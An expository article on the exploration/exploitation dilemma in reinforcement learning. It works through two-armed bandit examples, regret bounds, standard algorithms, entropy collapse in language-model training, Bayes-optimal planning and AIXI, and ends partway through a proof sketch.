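# The exploration/exploitation dilemma in reinforcement learning, and why an agent that seeks only knowledge does not face it

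## Learning by acting: the terms of the problem

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error to act in an unknown environment. The agent acts, receives a number that measures how well it is doing, and has to work out from such numbers what to do next. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that somebody has already labelled with the correct answer. A reinforcement learner has no such examples, so it has to explore its environment explicitly. *Exploitation versus Exploration*, a chapter in a survey of the field, describes this need to explore as a major difference between the two kinds of learning.

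The exploration/exploitation dilemma arises because an agent's actions determine both the reward it earns and what it learns. An agent that always repeats the action that has earned the most reward so far may never discover a better one, but if it keeps trying new actions, it gives up reward it already knows how to get. Doctors running a clinical trial face the same dilemma when they assign the next patient to a treatment.

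The problem is older than reinforcement learning. Statisticians know it as the multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds and must decide which to play and how often. Thompson proposed a method for it in 1933. Allied scientists worked on it during the Second World War and made so little progress that, according to the mathematician Peter Whittle, someone suggested dropping the problem over Germany to waste German scientists' time too. In 1952, Herbert Robbins gave it the form that researchers now commonly study.

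Control engineers met the same problem in dual control, the theory Alexander Feldbaum developed in 1960 for systems whose characteristics are unknown at the start. The controller has to steer the system as well as current information allows, but also disturb it on purpose to learn how it responds, much as the driver of an unfamiliar car tests the brakes before relying on them. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which solves a multi-step problem by working backwards from the last step, can in principle find the best balance between steering and learning, but the calculation is often too large to carry out.

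### The loop of action and reward

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, formalizes the problem in its most general form. At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. Leike gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and messages sent over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

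The environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next percept. The policy is another function, which takes a history and returns probabilities for the agent's next action, so it covers any situation that could come up. Leike mostly treats an agent and its policy as the same thing.

This setting assumes very little. Most work on reinforcement learning also assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action (a Markov decision process), and often that the environment contains no traps, meaning situations with lasting bad consequences that no action can escape. The theory of knowledge-seeking agents was developed in the general setting, where traps are possible and a single exploratory action can leave the agent unable to do anything useful afterwards.

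A reward-seeking agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards. Over an endless future that sum may be infinite, so the theory gives each future step k a weight γₖ and requires the weights to add up to a finite number. The value of a policy π in an environment ν is then

V(π, ν) = E[ Σₖ γₖ rₖ ]

where rₖ is the reward at step k and the expectation E runs over the histories that the policy and the environment produce together.

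The horizon is the number of future steps that count in the agent's planning. The simplest choice gives equal weight to the next m steps and none to anything later. Geometric discounting is more common. It gives each step a fixed fraction γ of the previous step's weight, so the weights shrink but never reach zero. The effective horizon is then the number of steps that carries all but a small share of the total weight. With γ = 0.9, the next 29 steps carry 95% of the weight; with γ = 0.99, it takes 299. The horizon's length affects exploration because an agent can use what it learns to gain reward only in the steps that remain, so a reward seeker with one step left gains nothing by learning.

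### Two arms, and what the agent believes about them

For example, an agent can pull either of two arms. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 every time, and the agent knows this. The untested arm is either good, with a reward of 1 every time, or bad, with a reward of 0 every time. The agent assigns a 40% probability to the untested arm being good and 60% to it being bad.

In Bayesian learning, the agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments it considers possible. Here the class has two members, "good" and "bad". The agent's prior consists of the probabilities it holds before its first pull, 0.4 and 0.6. The theory usually assumes that the true environment belongs to the class and that the prior gives every member a positive probability. The second condition matters because, as Leike explains, no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero.

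To predict what an action will bring, the agent averages over its hypotheses. The result is the mixture, written ξ:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e)

Here w(ν) is the agent's current probability for hypothesis ν, and ν(e) is the probability of percept e if that hypothesis is true. Under the mixture, the probability that the untested arm pays 1 is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. The expected reward is therefore 0.4, less than the 0.5 the safe arm pays.

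After each percept the agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the revised probabilities are its posterior. It multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the percept, then divides by the probability which the mixture gave to it:

new w(ν) = w(ν) · ν(e) / ξ(e)

If the untested arm yields a reward of 1, the weight of "good" becomes 0.4 × 1 / 0.4 = 1 and the agent is certain. If it yields 0, the weight of "bad" rises to 1 in the same way. Pulling the safe arm leaves the weights at 0.4 and 0.6, because both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.5 with certainty.

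Entropy puts a number on how uncertain the agent is:

Ent(w) = −Σ w(ν) · log₂ w(ν)

Entropy is measured in bits. An agent that is certain has an entropy of zero, and one that gives two hypotheses equal probability has an entropy of one bit. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the entropy is about 0.97 bits. Information gain is the entropy before an observation minus the entropy after it. Pulling the untested arm once yields about 0.97 bits whatever the outcome, while pulling the safe arm yields none, however many times the agent does it.

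So on present knowledge the safe arm is better by 0.1 a pull, yet only the untested arm teaches the agent anything.

The example is simpler than most real cases because one pull reveals whether the arm is good. Slot machines pay at random, so a single payout is only evidence. Suppose that a good arm paid 1 on 80% of pulls and a bad one on 20%, and both paid 0 otherwise. A payout of 1 would raise the probability that the arm is good from 0.4 to about 0.73, and the agent would still have roughly 0.85 bits of uncertainty. It would need many more pulls to be nearly sure, and if the arm is bad, most of those pulls would earn nothing.

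In another respect, the example is typical of bandits. Leike defines a bandit as a problem in which the agent observes only its reward, and the reward depends only on the arm it has just pulled. Pulling an arm therefore doesn't change what any arm will give later. Leike calls bandits the simplest reinforcement learning problems and notes that they already contain the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. The trade-off must therefore come from the agent's ignorance, not from traps or delayed consequences, although these make it worse.

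### Exploring and exploiting

Exploration means acting to learn about the environment, and exploitation means acting to get the most of what the agent values, given what it already knows. In the example, a reward seeker exploits by pulling the safe arm and explores by pulling the other. According to Leike, exploration is dangerous because the agent may walk into a trap, and it also means giving up reward the agent could have now.

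Exploration and exploitation are purposes, and one action can serve both. If the agent thought the untested arm 60% likely to be good, that arm would have an expected reward of 0.6. Pulling it would then be the best choice on present knowledge and also the only one from which the agent could learn anything, so there would be no dilemma. Whether the two purposes conflict depends on the probabilities in the agent's prior.

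The dilemma depends just as much on what the agent values. *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's online introduction to this family of agents, describes a "utility agent", which has a utility function instead of a reward signal. It forms beliefs and plans as the ordinary agent does, but maximises expected utility rather than expected reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner is the special case in which the utility of a percept equals the reward it contains.

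Which action counts as exploitation depends on what the agent values. Suppose an agent faces the same two arms with the same prior, but its utility is 1 when an arm pays exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. The safe arm is now worthless to it, and the untested arm has an expected utility of 0.4 per pull. This agent exploits by pulling the untested arm, which for the reward seeker was exploration and meant giving up expected immediate reward.

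Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe knowledge-seeking agents, whose only utility is the information they gain about their environment. They write that this "collapses the exploration-exploitation trade-off to simply exploration". Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on how one defines the trade-off.

### Three things called "the dilemma"

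People use the word for at least three different difficulties, and the disagreements are hard to follow without separating them.

One is a conflict of aims, in which the best action for reward differs from the best action for learning and the agent can take only one. On a single pull in the example, the safe arm offers 0.5 units of reward and no information, while the untested arm offers an expected 0.4 units and 0.97 bits. These figures don't determine how many bits a unit of reward is worth.

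People also use "dilemma" to mean a planning problem, in which some balance between exploring and exploiting may well be right but is hard to find. Aslanides poses this as a set of practical questions, including when and how often the agent should depart from the best policy it knows, and which strategy would then teach it the most. One can compare the alternatives by hand for a bandit with two arms, but this quickly becomes infeasible for larger problems. In the small grid of tiles that Aslanides and colleagues use for their experiments, the agent has five actions and sixteen possible observations. Even ignoring rewards, that gives 80 combinations per step and, in principle, more than 10¹⁹ sequences of ten steps. Aslanides approximates the calculation with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all.

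The remaining sense is a cost, the reward that an agent loses because it started out ignorant. The usual measure is regret. Over m steps it is

regret = (expected total reward of the best policy for the true environment) − (expected total reward of the agent)

An agent that pulls the safe arm ten times collects 5. If the untested arm is good, it could have collected 10, so its regret is 5. If the untested arm is bad, its regret is zero. An agent that tries the untested arm once and then keeps to the better arm has a regret of zero in the good case and 0.5 in the bad one. No policy has zero regret in both cases, because each arm is the wrong first pull in one of them.

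An agent can face some of these difficulties without the others. An agent with unlimited computing power has no planning problem, but it still loses half a unit when it tests an arm that turns out to be bad. If an agent starts with a prior probability of 0.6 that the arm is good, its aims don't conflict on the first pull, but it runs the same risk of losing half a unit.

The main positions on the dilemma differ over which of these difficulties an agent can avoid. Those who hold that the trade-off is unavoidable mean that an agent loses reward while it learns, and they can cite proofs of a lower bound on the regret of any agent that has to learn which action is best. Those who think that optimal planning already settles the matter mean that it removes the conflict between the aims of exploring and exploiting. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises a single quantity, its expected reward under its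 mixture, and takes into account what it will learn along the way. Leike points out that such an agent does explore when exploring is Bayes-optimal. On this view, the agent still loses reward while it learns, and computing the plan still takes work.

The argument from knowledge-seeking also addresses the conflict of aims, but removes it by changing what the agent values. Leike writes that knowledge-seeking agents do not have to balance exploration against exploitation and can concentrate on exploring. They pass up as much reward as before but do not count it. Their planning is no easier either, since Aslanides and colleagues note that their implementation differs from that of the reward-seeking Bayesian agent only in the utility function. A fourth position is that the conflict can be removed while keeping the reward, by giving the agent separate drives for reward and information. This position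 needs the most justification, because such an agent can still make only one pull at a time.

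## The view that a reward seeker must pay to learn

When payouts are random, an agent can never be quite sure which arm is better, and its regret keeps growing for as long as it plays. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved a limit on how slowly regret can grow. Their theorem is the main support for the view that a reward seeker must give up some reward to learn, whatever algorithm it uses.

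### The Lai-Robbins bound

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and both give 0 otherwise. The agent knows neither probability. Each pull of B gives 0.1 less reward on average than a pull of A, so the agent's regret is 0.1 times the expected number of times it pulls B. It should pull B rarely, but if it does so too rarely, it can't rule out that B is the better arm.

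How many pulls it needs depends on how much each one reveals. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one pull gives against a false hypothesis. If an arm really pays with probability p, and the hypothesis is that it pays with probability q, the divergence is

kl(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For arm B and the hypothesis that it pays as well as A, this gives

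kl(0.5, 0.6) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

Each pull of B provides an average of 0.0204 nats of evidence for the truth over the false hypothesis, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. After m pulls, the results are typically e^(0.0204·m) times as probable under the truth as under the false hypothesis. This ratio is only about 8 to 1 after 100 pulls, and it takes about 451 pulls to reach 10,000 to 1.

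To show how much evidence the agent needs, Lai and Robbins compare the real problem with a hypothetical one in which A is unchanged but B pays with a probability slightly above 0.6. They consider only rules whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, the number of pulls, on every problem the agent might face. B is the best arm in the hypothetical problem, so such a rule must choose it on nearly every pull. The probability that the rule chooses B only a few times in T pulls therefore cannot be much more than 1/T.

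The two problems differ only in B's rewards, so the agent can tell them apart only by pulling B. After m pulls of B, the results are at most about e^(0.0204·m) times as probable in the real problem as in the hypothetical one. If m is well below ln T / 0.0204, this ratio is much smaller than T, so an event with probability about 1/T in the hypothetical problem is still improbable in the real one. The rule will therefore almost certainly pull B at least about ln T / 0.0204 times in the real problem too.

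For any number of arms, the theorem is that as T grows without limit,

regret(T) / ln T ≥ Σ (μ\* − μⱼ) / kl(μⱼ, μ\*)

where μ\* is the average payout of the best arm, μⱼ is that of arm j, and the sum runs over all the worse arms. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.1 / 0.0204, or about 4.9. Over 10,000 pulls, ln T is about 9.2, which gives some 451 pulls of B and a loss of 45 rewards. An agent that divides its pulls equally loses 500, and one that locks on to B after a few unlucky results loses nearly 1,000.

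| Pulls | Lai-Robbins rate | Equal sampling | Locked on to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34 | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 56 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

At the Lai-Robbins rate, playing ten times as long adds only about 11 lost rewards, and the average loss per pull shrinks towards zero. The total loss never stops growing, however, because the longer the agent plays, the more it would lose by settling on the wrong arm, so it has to be surer that it has found the right one.

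The condition on the rule is necessary because an agent that always pulls A has no regret in this example. It does well by luck, and would incur regret on every pull if the arms were swapped. The theorem applies to agents that have to do well whichever arm is better.

### A rate, not a floor

The theorem describes what happens as T goes to infinity, so it does not show that every sensible agent loses at least 45 rewards in 10,000 pulls. At finite T the formula can even give impossible values. For arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.60 and 0.59, it gives a loss of about 440 over 10,000 pulls, but even an agent that always pulled the worse arm would lose only 100.

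Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, describe three phases in the growth of regret. At first the agent can't distinguish the arms, so it pulls them about equally often and its regret grows almost linearly. A transition follows as differences between the arms begin to show. Regret grows logarithmically only in the last phase, when the agent is already confident and new pulls merely confirm its ranking. With many arms, an application may never reach this phase. When they simulated a standard algorithm on six arms with payout probabilities between 0.005 and 0.05, its regret stayed below the supposed lower bound unless T was extremely large.

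A different bound does hold at every T. Garivier and colleagues recount that, for any strategy and any number of arms K ≥ 2, there is a problem on which the expected regret is at least one twentieth of √(KT) or T, whichever is smaller. With two arms and 10,000 pulls, this is about 7 rewards. The proof uses hard problems whose arms give a reward with probability one half or very slightly more. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) notes that guarantees of order √(KT) may be preferable in some cases because they don't depend on the arms' unknown reward distributions.

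Prior knowledge can remove the logarithm as well. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) studied an agent with two arms that knows the best average reward and the gap Δ between the arms, but not which arm is which. Their algorithm's regret never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ, however long it plays, because the agent can learn about B by pulling A. If the best average is 0.6 and the gap is 0.1, then once the agent finds that A averages 0.6, it knows that B averages 0.5 and doesn't have to pull B to check. They also showed that even with this knowledge, an agent must incur a regret of at least 1/Δ.

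### Four ways to explore

The standard bandit algorithms differ mainly in how they decide when to try an arm that looks worse.

Explore-then-commit pulls each arm a fixed number of times and then keeps to the one with the better average. In the example with 10,000 pulls, a rough calculation puts the expected loss at about 85 if the agent tries each arm 100 times, 36 if it tries each 300 times, and 100 if it tries each 1,000 times. With too short a test, the agent often picks the wrong arm, and with too long a test, it wastes pulls. The best length depends on the gap, which the agent doesn't know. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states that, as a result, if the agent fixes the length of its test in advance, its worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3).

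Epsilon-greedy pulls the arm with the best average so far, but with a small probability ε it picks an arm at random. With ε = 0.1 and two arms, 5% of all pulls go to B after the agent has identified A as the better arm. The agent loses 50 rewards in 10,000 pulls and 500 in 100,000, so regret grows in proportion to T. The agent can do better by letting ε shrink over time. Robbins's rule of 1952 works similarly: it tries each of two arms at preset, increasingly rare times and otherwise pulls the arm with the best average so far. The average loss per pull then goes to zero, but as Lai and Robbins observe, the best schedule depends on the rewards the agent is trying to learn about.

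An agent that uses upper confidence bounds decides when to explore based on its results so far. For each arm, it computes the highest average reward that those results still make plausible, then pulls the arm with the highest bound. An arm with few pulls has a wide margin of error, which raises its bound and favors another pull, and each pull narrows the margin. Lai and Robbins introduced a version that goes through the arms in turn and tries each one unless its upper bound has fallen below the leading arm's average, and they proved that its regret approaches their lower bound. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives guarantees for finite T whose leading constants also match the bound.

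In Thompson sampling, the method from 1933, the agent draws a possible payout probability for each arm from its posterior at each step, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. While the agent knows little about B, the draws for B vary widely and sometimes exceed those for A. As its beliefs about B narrow around 0.5, this happens less often. For arms that pay 0 or 1, the regret grows logarithmically, with the same constant as in the Lai-Robbins bound.

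Better algorithms have thus removed most of the waste, but they still have to go back to B now and then. The lower bound gives the long-run rate of these returns.

### When a single test takes many steps

An agent in a bandit problem can test any arm in one step, but in a general environment it may have to take a series of correct actions before it learns anything about the reward at the end, and exploring at random is then hopeless.

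In a chain of N states, each state has one action that leads forward and one that leads back to the start, and only the forward action in the last state earns a reward. An agent that chooses by flipping a coin gets from the start to the reward in N moves with probability 2^(−N). For N = 20 this is about one in a million, and the agent needs about 2.1 million moves on average to earn its first reward. An epsilon-greedy agent can do even worse if the backward action also earns a tiny reward, because it will come to prefer that action and go forward only when a random choice happens to pick forward. With ε = 0.1, the probability of twenty forward moves in a row is then about 1 in 10²⁶.

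An agent that remembers which actions it hasn't tried, and plans a route to them, needs far fewer moves. At worst it tries the wrong action first in every state and has to walk back each time, which takes 230 moves for N = 20. With planning, the number of moves grows with the square of N instead of exponentially. The agent still earns nothing from the chain until the last of those moves, and it gives up the tiny reward it could have collected at the start.

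### Environments where exploration never stops paying

In an ordinary bandit the agent explores less and less, so it gives up reward to learn mainly at the beginning. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes an environment in which learning continues to require giving up reward. The paper introduces it with a student who guesses digits of π for a teacher. The teacher pays more for a longer correct string and charges more for a longer wrong one, so the student can always earn more by learning another digit.

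In the formal version, the agent guesses the beginning of a secret sequence of positive integers. A correct guess of length k earns αᵏ, where α is greater than 1. A wrong guess of that length loses (α+1)/(τ−1) · α^(k−1), where τ is the average size of each integer under the prior. Take α = 2 and τ = 4, and suppose the agent already knows enough of the sequence to earn 8 per step. If it guesses one more integer, it has a one in four chance of being right and earning 16, and otherwise it loses 8. The expected result is −2, which is 10 less than it would get by repeating what it knows. But a correct guess lets it earn 16 instead of 8 on every later step.

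Arumugam and colleagues prove that an agent which always explores is never optimal here, and neither is one which at some point stops. An agent that only explores has a negative expected reward at every step because it never collects on what it has learned. For every finite horizon, they prove that some policy which mixes the two at random, with fixed probabilities, is at least as good as any other. They conjecture, but don't prove, that as the horizon grows the probability of exploiting approaches (α+1)/(α+τ), which is one half in the example. (They state this case for a discount factor γ of at least 0.85, but their own condition on τ requires γ to be above 8/9.)

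The result depends on rewards having no upper limit. When rewards are bounded, an optimal agent eventually stops exploring and relies on what it knows, even with infinitely many actions. Arumugam and colleagues argue that language models may be closer to the unbounded case, since a bound would imply a known limit to how satisfied a user could be with a response. That is debatable, because human ratings usually come on a fixed scale. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that, where the space of possible answers is vast, an agent may run out of time long before it has found every improvement.

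### Entropy collapse in language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model is the policy, and its actions are tokens, the pieces of words it writes one at a time. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to the same problem and gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. It then makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely.

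This method can learn only from differences between the model's own attempts. If all the responses to a problem are right, or all are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Researchers track the variety of attempts through policy entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token. Policy entropy measures how widely the model spreads its actions, while the entropy of an agent's beliefs measures how much the agent has left to learn about its environment.

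*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports training 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without trying to maintain entropy. In every run, entropy fell sharply at the start and then drifted towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

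They found that one curve fitted the relation between accuracy R and entropy H in all these runs:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data, but not on which of the tested algorithms the researchers used. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

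Cui and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, entropy falls when the actions that do better than average are also those the model already favours. Suppose a model chooses between two approaches to a problem and gives the correct one a probability of 0.8. If training raises this to 0.9, entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.47 bits. If the correct approach had started at 0.2 and risen to 0.3, entropy would have risen from 0.72 to 0.88 bits. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, the model already favoured the better actions throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

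The usual remedy is to reward the model for high entropy. Cui and colleagues found that a small bonus had little effect and a large one made entropy explode, while an intermediate value held it steady but didn't beat other methods. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that during such an explosion, the model's answers to competition problems became meaningless. Cui and colleagues got better results by limiting how much the model learned from the very few tokens that drove the collapse, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. With the better of their two methods, average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for one with 32 billion.

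Later work has reported the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. According to *STARE* (2026), entropy collapse limits the number of useful training steps, and sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, only delays the collapse. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) reports that a model kept improving on more data when the researchers filtered its training samples to keep entropy on a chosen curve.

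These results bear on only half of the argument. In a bandit, every pull of the worse arm counts as lost reward. In training, a failed attempt uses computing time, and the developer cares about how good the final model is. The experiments therefore show what a learner loses by exploring too little, as the agent that locks on to arm B does, but not how much reward it gives up by exploring.

Even the claim that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy is disputed. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters, using an entropy bonus that adjusted automatically to keep entropy near its value before training. The model's accuracy on a competition mathematics exam kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus, which had improved quickly and then stalled. So a model can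 improve without using up its entropy, although the stalled run is consistent with Cui and colleagues' view that entropy collapse is harmful. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to 0.63 on an instruction-following test. Cui and colleagues caution that their curve may not be universal, and they saw no relation between entropy and performance once they had intervened.

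Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, start from two strange findings. Some researchers had improved models by training them to be more certain, which discourages exploration. Others had used random rewards, which carry no information about the right answer and should prevent exploitation. In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues found that random rewards improved several model families, not only the one that may have already seen the test problems. Random rewards also lowered entropy, because the algorithm limits each update, but lower entropy alone didn't explain the gains. They acknowledge that in other experiments random rewards gave no consistent benefit and sometimes did harm. If they are right, a change in entropy doesn't reliably show whether a model is learning.

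Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, go further and call the trade-off "largely a measurement artifact". They look at the model's internal states instead of its tokens, and measure exploration by how many independent directions these states span during a response. They measure exploitation by how far this span grows beyond its earlier average. The two measures are almost uncorrelated, and a training method that encourages both raised accuracy by up to 21.4 percentage points on one exam. But growth in this span isn't exploitation in the sense of acting to get the most reward. In their data, wrong answers often scored higher than right ones on both measures. The experiment gives good reason to distrust token entropy, but it doesn't show that an agent can pursue reward and information without conflict.

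Other researchers share that distrust. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that a model can keep its token entropy high by varying its wording, or by choosing at random among tokens that all lead to invalid reasoning. A model can also become certain about routine tokens while still trying different strategies. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a run in which token entropy collapsed, but the variety of strategies stayed high and tracked accuracy.

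Measures that go beyond single tokens also show a loss of variety. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared six training objectives at two model sizes and counted distinct ways of reaching a correct answer. The estimated number shrank in every trained model with a reportable result, though the problem sets were small and another model judged whether the reasoning was valid. *BODHI* (2026) used mazes to separate a useful loss of variety, in which a model learns to avoid illegal moves, from a harmful one. A model trained by reinforcement learning was more accurate than one trained to imitate another model's answers, but the imitator did better when the researchers blocked illegal moves for both. This fits the view that reinforcement learning had also narrowed the choice among legal routes.

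## The view that optimal planning already settles the trade-off

Each of the bandit algorithms above needs a rule for when to try an arm that looks worse. In Bayesian decision theory, such rules substitute for a calculation that an agent with enough computing power could carry out. The agent computes the expected total reward, under its mixture, of every possible plan, including plans of the form "try this arm, then decide", and follows the best one. That total already includes any reward the agent expects to gain by learning, so a Bayes-optimal agent needs no exploration bonus, exploration schedule or random moves.

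### How a test pays for itself

Take again the safe arm, which pays 0.5, and the untested arm, with its 40% chance of always paying 1. Suppose the agent has T pulls left. If it tries the untested arm first and the arm is good, it earns 1 on every pull. If the arm is bad, it earns nothing once and goes back to the safe arm for the other T − 1 pulls. Its expected total is

0.4 · T + 0.6 · 0.5 · (T − 1) = 0.7T − 0.3

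Staying with the safe arm for T pulls earns 0.5T. With one pull left, testing earns 0.1 less than staying. With two pulls left, testing earns 1.1 and staying earns 1.0, so the agent explores whenever T is at least 2.

The test lowers expected reward on the first pull by 0.1, but it gives the agent a 40% chance of earning an extra 0.5 on each later pull, which is worth 0.2 · (T − 1) on average. Information can therefore be valued in terms of reward. The 0.97 bits from the first pull are worth nothing when T = 1, 0.2 when T = 2 and 1.8 when T = 10. This value depends on what the agent can do with the information, not on the number of bits, so learning the colour of the paint inside the machine would be worth nothing to this agent at any horizon.

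The decision changes if the prior gives the untested arm a lower probability of being good. If that probability is p, testing is worthwhile only when T is greater than (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.01, T must exceed 99.

| Pulls left | Safe arm only | Test first, p = 0.4 | Test first, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 4.56 |
| 99 | 49.5 | 69.0 | 49.5 |
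| 200 | 100.0 | 139.7 | 100.5 |

Geometric discounting has the same effect as a limited number of pulls. With p = 0.4, the agent tests the arm if its discount factor γ is above 1/3, and with p = 0.01 only if γ is above 98/99. In either case, if the agent tests the arm at all, it does so immediately, because a later test leaves less time to use the result.

### Planning over beliefs

When payouts are random, the agent can no longer learn an arm's average payout from one pull, so its plan has to account for how its beliefs might change. Bayes-adaptive planning does this by treating the agent's current probabilities as part of its state. Each action then yields an immediate reward and changes those probabilities, and the agent can plan for both with ordinary dynamic programming.

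In the random version, the untested arm pays 1 on 80% of pulls if it is good and on 20% if it is bad. A payout moves the agent's probability that the arm is good from 0.4 to about 0.73, a miss moves it to about 0.14, and a payout followed by a miss returns it to 0.4. Working backwards from the last pull, we find that testing the arm and staying with the safe one tie when two pulls remain. With three left, testing is better, with an expected total reward of about 1.57 against 1.5. The noise makes each pull less informative, so the agent needs more remaining pulls to justify testing.

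The number of possible belief states grows quickly with more arms, and for a long time this made the exact solution look hopeless. In 1979 John Gittins showed that for bandits with independent arms and geometric discounting, the agent can compute one number for each arm separately and pull the arm with the highest. An arm's Gittins index is the fixed payment per pull at which the agent would be equally happy to start on the arm, with the option of leaving it later, or to take the payment forever. For the simple untested arm, which reveals itself in one pull, the index λ solves

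λ = p + (1 − p) · γ · λ

so that λ = p / (1 − (1 − p)γ). With p = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, the index is about 0.87, although the arm's expected reward on the next pull is only 0.4. The agent would turn down a guaranteed 0.8 per pull to try it. The excess of 0.47 is what the chance to learn adds, and it comes out of expected reward alone. As Leike notes, an index strategy can even achieve the best possible long-run regret rate in bandits.

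No such shortcut exists for environments in general, where an action can change what later actions will bring, so there the planning problem remains.

### AIXI

The most ambitious version of this view is AIXI, a theoretical agent Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent whose hypothesis class contains every environment a computer program can generate. Its prior gives an environment ν a weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

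Aslanides and colleagues write out the calculation for choosing an action. Leaving out the discount weights, and looking m steps ahead, AIXI takes the first action in

max over a₁ Σ over e₁ … max over aₘ Σ over eₘ of (r₁ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

where a stands for actions, e for percepts and r for the rewards they contain. The value of learning comes from the order of the operations. The choice of a₂ stands inside the sum over e₁, so the agent may choose its second action differently for each thing it might observe after the first. In the two-arm example with two pulls, the best plan that fixes both pulls in advance earns 1.0, by staying safe throughout. Trying the untested arm and then choosing according to the result earns 1.1.

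AIXI's formula has no term for exploration, but AIXI still explores when that raises its expected reward. The blog post *Emergent Exploration* illustrates this with a world of two places. Place A always gives a reward of 0. Place B either always gives 1 or always gives −1, with equal probability. The agent starts in A and has L steps. If rewards come on arrival, moving to B earns L when B is good. When B is bad, the agent gets −1 and then returns to A. The average is 0.5(L − 1). For any L above 1, this is more than the 0 it would earn by staying in A, so AIXI tries B. The post extends the argument to active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label for it. Many methods reward the program for choosing varied or uncertain examples, but a program that picked whichever example would most reduce its expected future error would explore without that reward.

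Nobody can run AIXI because no program can compute its prior exactly. It shows what the planning view implies if we ignore limits on computation.

### When the agent stops looking for good

The main objection to this view is that a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring while it is still wrong, and never start again. This can happen even in a bandit problem.

Let the discount factor be 0.9, and let the untested arm be the random one, with a prior probability of 0.4 that it is good. The optimal plan is to pull the untested arm and abandon it as soon as its misses outnumber its payouts. If the first pull pays nothing, the probability that the arm is good falls to about 0.14. Another try would then lose about 0.04 in expected discounted reward, so the agent moves to the safe arm. The agent learns nothing from the safe arm, so its beliefs and its decision never change after that. A good arm misses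 on the first pull 20% of the time, and when later runs of bad luck are included, the agent abandons a good arm forever with probability 1/4. From then on it loses an average of 0.3 per pull, so its regret grows in proportion to time, far faster than the logarithmic rate of Lai and Robbins.

A richer prior does not prevent this. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) proved that AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any fixed prior. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, its value approaches that of the best policy for that environment.

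Leike gives a version of the proof. In an environment μ, one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. The other sends the agent on a detour that gives no reward. The later the agent enters the detour, the longer it lasts, so an agent that enters at step t can expect at most 1/t of the maximum value. With γ = 0.9, the detour takes 44 steps at t = 100 and 66 steps at t = 1,000.

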